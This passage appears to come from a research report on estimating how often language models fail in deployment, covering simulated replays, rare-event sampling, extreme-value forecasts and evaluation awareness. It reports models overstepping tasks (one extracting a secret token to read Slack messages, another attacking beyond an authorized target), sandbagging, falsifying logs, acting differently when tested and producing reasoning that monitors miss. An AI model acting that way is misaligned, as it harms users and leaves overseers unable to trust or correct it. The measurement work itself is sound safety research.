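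To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The runs may still differ in ways that GPT-5.4 overlooks but that affect the tested model. A more direct check is whether the simulation reproduces known misbehavior rates. According to OpenAI, when GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, its rates were just about within the error bars of those in the real runs.

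### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI published forecasts of disallowed content for GPT-5.5 before its release, but it has not been able to check them fairly. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the simulation software had since changed too much for GPT-5.5's production rates to be comparable with the forecasts.

The harassment forecast fell from about 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI ran both models through the new software, it found no significant difference between them on harassment. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment, and a reader who compared the two cards would wrongly conclude that the newer model was more than six times as safe.

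OpenAI compared a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that biases shared by both would cancel. It forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall for the two models. Only two categories changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and poor responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance.

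OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic and found a median error of 1.2× against its production rates. This is evidence that the environment was fairly realistic, but the replay doesn't measure errors from changes in traffic or test the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news report on the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, notes that many of OpenAI's observations of misaligned behavior in the model came from simulated deployments. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol more often took actions that went beyond what the user wanted, although the rates remained low.

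OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor rated misbehavior from 0 to 4, where 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

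| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The difference in severe flags is too large to be chance. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. But the improvement is smaller than OpenAI's hardest tests suggested. In the ExploitGym test with the planted target, Sol attacked in more than half the runs and Astra in none, but on ordinary coding tasks Astra had nearly half as many severe flags as Sol. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol.

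Astra's behavior may have improved less than the flags imply. OpenAI identified misbehavior by judging the model's private reasoning, and it reports in the same card that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed some misbehavior. The simulation was also somewhat less convincing than the earlier one. The judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time, and Astra reasoned about being in a test more often than Sol did.

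OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, cites the halving of severe flags as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol. The system card more cautiously describes the result as most useful for judging the risk of using Astra inside the company, because outside customers use it differently. Neither document gives a rate of severe misbehavior in Astra's real use to compare with the 0.063%.

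OpenAI repeated the exercise later in September for GPT-6 Sol. On 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 severe flags, 36% fewer than the 66 GPT-5.6 Sol received. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0.131%, almost the same as the 0.135% in the Astra comparison, so the measurement was at least stable over a few weeks.

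## How can failures too rare for a random sample be estimated?

A random sample of 1 million conversations will probably not contain a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A developer would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one, and about 1 billion to measure the rate with a standard error of 10% of its value. Such failures still happen often in a popular product. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure in 1 of every 10 million messages would occur about 250 times a day.

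Developers can search where these failures seem most likely, then correct the estimate for this focus. They can also use the model's output probabilities to estimate how often it would produce failures that nobody has seen.

### Oversampling with recorded probabilities

Suppose a developer draws conversations from its logs at random for review, but gives suspicious ones a higher chance of selection. Let πᵢ be the probability of selecting conversation i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the reviewer finds a failure in it and 0 if not. The estimated failure rate for all N conversations in the log is

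R̂ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the reviewed conversations. A failure that had a 1 in 5 chance of selection counts as five, because on average four others like it went unreviewed. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who published it in 1952. Dividing by πᵢ does the same job as an importance weight, except that the developer chose πᵢ and so knows it exactly. Even if the suspicions are badly wrong, the estimate is unbiased as long as every conversation has some chance of selection.

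Most hard tests don't come with the probability that each input was selected. If a tester browses the logs and saves 40 failures, nobody can tell whether they represent 40 failures in the traffic or 40,000. Her chance of opening any given conversation depended on what she searched for and when she stopped, and she can't reconstruct it afterwards. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes the same point about red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. Such a search can be used to estimate how common the failures are only if the tester can compute how much more often it picks each input than ordinary sampling would.

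A developer who wants to reuse a collection of failures for estimation should therefore record which log they came from, how the conversations were scored, how many conversations received each score, and how many with each score were randomly selected for review.

### Flagged and unflagged conversations

In this invented example, a classifier scans 10 million conversations and flags 10,000 as suspicious. Reviewers then read a random sample from each group.

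| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Reviewed | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 5 | About 1 in 500 |
| Failures found | 40 | 0 |
| Estimated failures in the group | 200 | 0 |
| 95% range | 145 to 255 | 0 to 1,500 |

The estimate is 200 failures in 10 million conversations, or 2 per 100,000. But by the rule of three, finding no failures in a sample of 20,000 unflagged conversations still allows a rate as high as 3 in 20,000, or about 1,500 failures among all unflagged conversations. The total could then be 1,700, or 17 per 100,000.

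Nearly all of the upper limit comes from conversations that the classifier did not flag. Reviewing the other 8,000 flagged conversations would give the exact number of flagged failures but would not change the limit of 1,500 on unflagged failures. To lower that limit to 200, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 unflagged conversations without finding a failure.

The classifier is still useful because it raises the lower limit. If the log contains only 200 failures, a random sample of 22,000 from all 10 million conversations would include none of them 64% of the time. The developer would then know only that the rate was below about 14 per 100,000. With the classifier, she knows that the rate is at least about 1.5 per 100,000, though her upper limit is no better.

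A single failure among the unflagged conversations would count as 500 failures and raise the estimate from 2 to 7 per 100,000. A reviewer who wrongly marked one of these conversations as a failure would raise it just as much. Reviewers should check any such case with particular care, but dropping it as an outlier would bias the estimate.

The upper limit would be much lower if the developer knew what share of failures the classifier catches. If it catches 90%, the 200 flagged failures would imply a total of about 222. User complaints could help measure that share, but the result may be too high. People probably complain about the more obvious failures, which the classifier is also more likely to flag.

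Oversampling also can't find a failure that isn't in the log. At a rate of 1 in 10 million, a log of 10 million conversations has a 37% chance of containing no failures. An unreleased model has no log, but a developer can apply the same design to replayed conversations by flagging their openings and having the new model answer the selected ones.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Two models can each fail once in 10 million conversations for different reasons. One fails every time on a very unusual kind of input and never on anything else. The other has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing on any given input, because it chooses its words partly at random. In the formula for the deployment rate, R = Σ p(x) m(x), the first model's m(x) is 1 only for inputs where p(x) is tiny, while the second model's m(x) is tiny for every input.

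Running one prompt millions of times would reveal the second model's failures but would almost certainly miss the first model's, because the tester is unlikely to have picked a prompt that triggers them. Methods for estimating rare failures therefore differ in which kind of rarity they address, and a good estimate of one kind is little help in estimating the other.

### Searching for rare inputs

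Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs in a deliberately simple setting, using small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with one, two or four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random fragments of Python code beginning with "if". They drew each token (a word or part of a word) independently with known probabilities, so they could calculate the exact probability of any input. A "failure" meant that the model produced a particular token next. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so a given input either caused the failure every time or never did.

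To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution. They then selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

Wu and Hilton's two search methods shift the input distribution toward tokens that raise the target's score, then reweight each success by p/q. One adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that cause the failure only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, where they think such combinations matter more.

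They also tried a method that doesn't search for failing inputs. It records the network's final internal activations on random inputs, splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. From 65,000 real sets of activations, this would produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would lead to the target token. This method did better than random sampling but worse than both searches.

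Search has a weakness that recombination avoids. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. A search would fail to find such an input, but treating the hash as random makes it easy to estimate how common each output is.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reran the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, and the searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They propose multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million can be split into eight steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10.

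Their version works on activations instead of text:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, and draw a large set of activations from it.
2. Score each one by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
3. Discard the low scorers, note what share survived, and replace the discarded ones with copies of survivors.
4. Move the copies around at random, keeping them plausible under the fitted distribution and above the current score.
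5. Repeat until the target token is the top choice, then multiply the shares together.

Whether splitting beats the older methods depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. Wu and Hilton's measure penalizes an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high. It is also infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu designed a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. With roughly equal penalties, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination did better than splitting because its estimates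 tend to be too high.

A method that overestimates on average, which a safety team might reasonably prefer, can still underestimate the probability of a particular failure. Parulekar and Liu report that errors for individual tokens had a spread of about 0.6 to 3.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, depending on the method, or a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000. The true probabilities were also uncertain, because at a probability of 1 in a billion, 4.3 billion runs produce only about four successes, which gives a standard error of 48%.

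Splitting can also reach activations that no real text would produce, in which case it measures the probability of something that can't happen. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a safety certificate. Since the benchmark uses tiny models and single-token failures, it shows little about how any of these methods would perform on a current chatbot.

### Sampling rare outputs from one prompt

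Models that refuse a harmful request once often comply if someone keeps asking. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, without any jailbreaks. The study compared one reply, made of the model's most likely words, with 10,000 replies sampled at random.

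| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Grading errors may inflate the last column, since wrongly flagging just 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would be enough to count 63% of requests.

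Sampling 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the replies. They make an unsafe copy of the model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. They then sample replies from the copy and weight each harmful one by the original model's probability of writing exactly that reply, divided by the copy's probability. Both probabilities can be computed exactly because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes.

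Suppose the original model complies once in 10,000 attempts and the steered copy complies half the time. Of 500 replies from the copy, about 250 will be harmful, and their weights will average 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 replies from the original model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

This works well only if the copy fails in much the same words as the original would. If steering is too strong, the original would almost never write most of the copy's harmful replies, and a few replies get nearly all the weight in the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by blending the original model's probabilities into the copy's, or by letting the copy write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They choose the settings by testing them on a tenth of the prompts.

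The method generally matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out prompts for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful reply, so the method's accuracy on the rarest failures is unknown. For one request, it put Phi-4's rate of harmful replies at 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues also tested sycophancy and invented facts, using 20 leading but harmless prompts for each, and found that the advantage over ordinary sampling was largest when failures were rarest.

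Even a precise estimate of a model's failure rate on one prompt can be a poor guide to its rate on similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. If users used all 26 wordings equally often, the average rate would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the rate for the original.

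Long agent tasks would be harder. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Their formula for conversations multiplies the weights for the individual turns, which makes the overall weights much more unequal. If the logarithm of each turn's weight varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the effective sample size after 20 turns would be under 1% of the number of runs.

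### Splitting partial replies

Liu and colleagues avoid the unsafe copy by sampling only from the original model. They start many replies to the same prompt and pause at intervals to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then give each group about the same number of continuations. To do this, they copy replies that seem likely to fail, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

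Suppose 100 unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.01, and 2 of them look more likely than the rest to end in failure. The method replaces those 2 with 50 copies that split their combined weight of 0.02, so each copy has a weight of 0.0004. It cuts the other 98 replies to 50, which split the remaining 0.98. If 5 of the copies made from the first 2 replies end in failure, and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

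The estimate is unbiased for any way of grouping the replies, but bad grouping makes it very noisy. In one test, a small story-writing model had to continue a harmless story, and about 1.2 in 100,000 continuations failed by being toxic. Grouping by the model's internal activations early on and by a toxicity score later was at best about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, presumably because the first few words of a story reveal little about how toxic it will become.

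Even the best version was imprecise. Its estimates over 40 runs averaged 1.29 failures per 100,000 samples, close to the reference value of 1.24, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0, so a single run could easily be off by more than the rate itself. The reference value rests on only 13 failures in about a million samples, so the close agreement is partly luck. Liu and colleagues' implementation of the steering method did worse, with a standard deviation of 3.7, compared with about 2.9 for ordinary sampling with the same budget.

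They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, where their method came closer to the reference rates than steering did. These failures occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of replies, so they were not very rare. For the disinformation prompt, the spread in the method's estimates between runs was about 0.5 percentage points, no smaller than the standard error from the same number of ordinary samples.

A more distinctive advantage is that the samples remain usable if the definition of failure widens. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, so that milder content also counted, the true rate for one prompt rose from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Estimates from their reused samples were off by 1% to 14%, depending on the grouping, while the estimate from the steering method's reused samples was 58% too low. A copy steered toward one kind of failure rarely produces the kinds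 that a later policy adds. Since developers often revise their policies and graders, reusing samples could save a lot of repeated testing.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In the forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe version of a model without reweighting its replies. They blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B, in varying proportions, with those of a version that no longer refuses. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. For example, if blends that are 70%, 80% and 90% original complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, Pernice and Aranguri would forecast 0.01% for the original.

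They tested this on prompts that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. The task was to distinguish prompts it complied with at least once in 100,000 attempts from those it never complied with. The method did this as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies. It also beat importance sampling, but they drew the importance samples from the fully unsafe version, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

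Sorting prompts correctly doesn't require accurate probabilities, since a forecast that was always a hundred times too high would have sorted them just as well. The method also depends on the logarithm of the compliance rate following a straight line, which Pernice and Aranguri observed in their data but warn may not hold elsewhere. If the line bends near the original model, more samples from the blends would not correct the resulting error in the estimate.

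### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, deal with both kinds of rarity. They measure the model's chance of failing on each query in a small sample, then forecast the highest chance for any query in a much larger sample. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers apply to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

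If p is a query's failure probability, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. In many distributions, the share of queries with a score above ψ falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale once ψ is high enough. The highest score expected among n queries is then the value of ψ that solves

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

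When the probabilities on the line are written as powers of ten, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The worst of 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would probably have found no failures.

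In their main experiments, they had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, meant to elicit instructions for making the substance. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, instead of generating and grading replies. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

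Over a wider range of settings, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

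A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to measuring actual compliance. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The worst query's failure probability is not a deployment rate, but Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when n queries get one reply each. If a developer has that forecast, and the queries are independent draws from the same traffic, she can convert it:

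R = −ln(1 − chance of at least one failure) / n

A 50% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries corresponds to a rate of about 0.7 per 100,000. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 20.

These forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries. A forecast from 1,000 attempts to extract weapons information applies to the next million such attempts, not to a million ordinary conversations. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes. Their largest extrapolation was by a factor of about 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would require a factor of a million.

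For a related forecast, Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into groups of 30% and 70%. Using their per-prompt estimates for the smaller group, they accurately predicted the highest risk in the larger one. Each request had 25 rewordings, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. The result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings more than for new subjects.

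### What each method needs to know about the inputs

The methods differ most in what the tester must know about deployment traffic. Real logs provide a random sample of inputs, but no formula for how likely any particular input is.

| Method | Kind of rarity | Knowledge of inputs | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversampling with recorded probabilities | Both | A log to draw from | Its replies |
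| Input search (Wu and Hilton) | Inputs | The exact probability of any input | Internal gradients |
| Splitting activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs | A random sample | Internal activations |
| Steered copy (Angell and colleagues) | Outputs | One prompt | Weights |
| Splitting replies (Liu and colleagues) | Outputs | One prompt | Internal activations, for the best versions |
| Blending with a less safe model (Pernice and Aranguri) | Outputs | One prompt | Token scores, plus the less safe model |
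| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Both | A random sample | Output probabilities or many replies per query |

Input search is therefore the hardest method to apply to real traffic. The three methods that need only one prompt are easier to run, but none produces a deployment rate by itself. To get one, a developer could draw conversation openings at random from the logs, estimate the new model's failure probability for each, and average the results. Angell and colleagues suggest something similar as future work.

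That average would still miss rare inputs. Suppose 1 in 100,000 openings leads to failure 10% of the time and the others never do, so the overall failure rate is 1 in a million. A random sample of 10,000 openings has a 90% chance of including none of the dangerous ones, and the average would then be zero even if every estimate were perfect. If a classifier could flag 0.1% of the log and catch all the dangerous openings, 10,000 openings drawn from the flagged group would include about 100 dangerous ones. The developer would also have to sample the unflagged group, which would again determine most of the upper limit on the overall rate.

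## What does reweighting leave uncorrected?

A tester can count every trigger correctly and still get the deployment rate wrong, because she multiplies those counts by failure rates measured in a test. Reweighting changes how much each test result counts, but it can't correct a result that would have been different in real use. The result may differ because the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It may also differ because the released product has safeguards, instructions, tools and users that the test left out or only imitated.

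### How often models recognize a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. For detection, they recorded how often the model, when asked, classified records of its own activity as a test. For verbalized awareness, they used a monitor to search its private reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an evaluation. For metagaming, they used another monitor to look for reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the work, whether or not the model considered the situation a test.

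| GPT-5.2 records | Production | Replayed production | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Verbalized awareness | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Replayed conversations look almost exactly like production conversations on all three measures, which is a strong reason to use replay. The detector recognized tests mostly by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The production conversations it mistook for tests were largely ones in which people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

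These measures don't establish how often GPT-5.2 knew it was in a test while it was working. A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and it can correctly identify a test when asked even if it would not have considered the question otherwise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats verbalized awareness as a lower bound and prompted detection as close to an upper bound. For the scheming tests, the true rate of awareness could be anywhere from 27% to 100%.

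The 26.8% also depends heavily on the mix of tests. One of the 15 scheming tests, in which the model could sabotage a safety evaluation, produced about 97% of the flagged runs. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 runs, and the monitor flagged 43.7% of those 6,000. Eight of the other tests had no flagged runs. If each test counted equally, the average flag rate would be 4.5%.

A reply that doesn't mention testing is weak evidence that the model is unaware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In every model, the probe distinguished benchmark prompts from real chats better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to an honesty benchmark contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely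 predicted whether the reply would contain one (the correlation never exceeded 0.19). The probe may partly be detecting differences in style or subject, so its score isn't a direct measure of what the model believes either.

### Which way the bias runs

Models may behave better when they recognize a test, which would make tests understate misbehavior. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, tested this by adding a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. The sentence greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested.

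Anthropic tried the opposite intervention on Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, notably cooperation with misuse, according to the system card as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic saw two possible explanations. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggested. Or considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognizes misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests and the original test result would still apply to them.

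Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, make a similar distinction between suspicion caused by the task and suspicion caused by the test environment. An agent asked to do something with very high stakes might reasonably suspect a test even if the request is real. If it would be equally suspicious in deployment, its suspicion doesn't bias the estimate. Suspicion caused by a fake-looking tool result does bias the estimate, because the real tool would not arouse it. In their improved coding environment, three Claude models could barely distinguish ordinary simulated tasks from real ones, but still found the sabotage scenarios much more test-like. A more realistic environment would probably not remove the suspicion in those scenarios.

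Tests can also overstate misbehavior. A model that recognizes an artificial scenario may misbehave because it thinks the designers want it to. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, argue that this explains some results that other researchers attribute to scheming. In their experiments, models told that they were talking to real users still classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations. They reason that a scheming model that suspected a test should have behaved well, but models still misbehave under such conditions. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because their probes could not separate sycophancy from scheming inside a model and, as they concede, a sophisticated schemer might distrust the cues and misbehave anyway.

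A model can also recognize a test and misjudge what it rewards. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how a model might correctly infer that a test concerns alignment but wrongly conclude that it should obey a dangerous instruction. In one test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs between a late stage of o3's training and its release, while misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test of falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. Other things changed during that training, so metagaming may not have caused either change in misbehavior. But neither result fits the idea that models simply behave better when they think about grading.

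The best evidence that the bias has no single direction comes from making tests more realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues used Petri, in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays everyone in it. They had a copy of the tested model criticize each of the auditor's messages and choose the version that looked most like real use. The average score for concerning behavior rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

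Awareness was probably not the main cause of the difference. The realistic scenarios were also longer, subtler and less extreme. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior had been drastic action that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing, and the revised scenarios no longer provoked it. But Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests once they were part of routine work. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a separate study of Gemini agents, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage to nearly zero.

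Asking a model what it believes is not enough to predict how it will act. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) studied an Anthropic model in simulations after a security incident. Researchers made more and more edits to the summary of earlier work that the model received. With more edits, Mythos 5 more often answered correctly that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it attacked just as often.

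### What the released product adds

Importance weights could cover everything the model receives, but testers usually base them on the prompts alone. If a prompt in deployment always comes with instructions or tools that the test lacks, testers cannot learn what difference these make by reweighting the prompts.

Safeguards outside the model can make a released product safer than the test results imply. OpenAI runs its Challenging Prompts tests and jailbreak tests on Astra without these safeguards, to check the model's own behavior. In production, classifiers also help block harmful assistance, and a system called safety context combines warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI also monitors all external use of Astra with tools for misaligned behavior. According to OpenAI's launch post, the test in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked beyond its authorized target 48% of the time also ran without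 production safeguards.

If a classifier blocks 90% of harmful replies, a 30% failure rate in the model becomes a 3% rate of harmful replies reaching users. But multiplying by the classifier's average miss rate may give too low an estimate, because disguised requests that make the model fail may also make the classifier fail. Testers should also state whether their estimate counts all of the model's failures or only those that reach users.

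System prompts and tool definitions can change the model's behavior directly. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran coding tests inside software that developers use, such as Claude Code, instead of letting the auditor invent it. On their 0-to-1 scale, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score for concerning behavior rose from 0.31 to 0.41, while Opus 4.7's and GPT-5.5's fell slightly. The tests covered only 12 scenarios and a rewording of each, so these changes are rough estimates. The auditor still invented the tool results, so errors like those in the replays discussed earlier could remain.

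Real users also react to what the model does. A test that grades one reply can't measure what happens when a user argues, rephrases a request or gradually becomes more dependent. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of complying each time someone makes a harmful request. A user who stops after one refusal has a 10% chance of getting help, but one who tries up to four times has a 34% chance.

Simulated users only partly solve this problem. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites studies in which simulated users were more cooperative than real ones, and in which an agent's success rate depended on which model played the user. A simulated user who gives up too easily would make persistent misuse look rarer than it is. One who gives unusually clear information could hide failures that occur when real people are confused.

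### How much the estimate could change

A tester can model these differences by assuming that the failure rate in deployment is k times the rate in the test (k here is not a stratum label). If k is 0.1, the test overstates the failure rate tenfold, and if k is 10, it understates it tenfold.

In the three-type example, the reweighted estimate was 0.23%. Suppose the ordinary prompts came from real traffic, so that only the failure rates under high and mild pressure are in doubt. The middle column below multiplies those two failure rates by k. The last column keeps the failure rates fixed and multiplies the prevalence of both kinds of pressure by k, reducing the share of ordinary prompts so that the total stays at 100%.

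| Multiplier | Deployment rate if failure rates are wrong | Deployment rate if prevalence is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 2.5 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The two kinds of error have nearly the same effect, so the one with the wider plausible range matters more. The results differ at 10 mainly because a failure rate can't exceed 100%, and the rate under high pressure was already 30%. In both columns, the estimate stays near or above 0.1% because ordinary prompts alone contribute that much.

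For a developer with recent logs, prevalence probably adds less uncertainty than k. In the replays described earlier, a change of traffic altered no misbehavior rate by more than about 2.5×. That is only a rough guide to how much one trigger's prevalence might change, but varying prevalence by that factor in either direction gives a range of 0.15% to 0.42%. Varying k from 0.1 to 10 gives a much wider range, 0.11% to 1.2%. Varying both by these amounts gives 0.10% to 2.8%.

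An outsider may not have this advantage. The same moderation tool flagged 38 times as much content in one public chat collection as in another. If a trigger's prevalence were that uncertain, it could range from about a sixth of a middle estimate to six times it, and the deployment rate could be from 0.12% to 0.89%.

An earlier version of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiment provides a limited check on whether it is reasonable to let k vary from 0.1 to 10. More realistic audits raised the average score for concerning behavior from 23% to 36% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 10% to 18% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 14% to 16% for Opus 4.7. These are ratios of 1.6, 1.8 and 1.1, all well inside the range. But they compare average severity scores, not failure rates, and the improved audits were still easy to recognize as audits. When Sonnet 4.6 compared them with real transcripts, it judged the audit more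 realistic only 35% of the time. The near-disappearance of sabotage in the Gemini study suggests that k could be much further from 1 for a particular behavior.

Counting more conversations would reduce the uncertainty about prevalence but not about k. To narrow k, the developer needs failure rates from real use or from a faithful replay of it. Until she has those rates, she can report the value of k that would change her decision. For example, if she would delay the release at a deployment failure rate of 0.5%, that value is about 3.1 here. Readers can then judge whether failures under real pressure could plausibly be three times as common as in the test.

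### Comparisons between models

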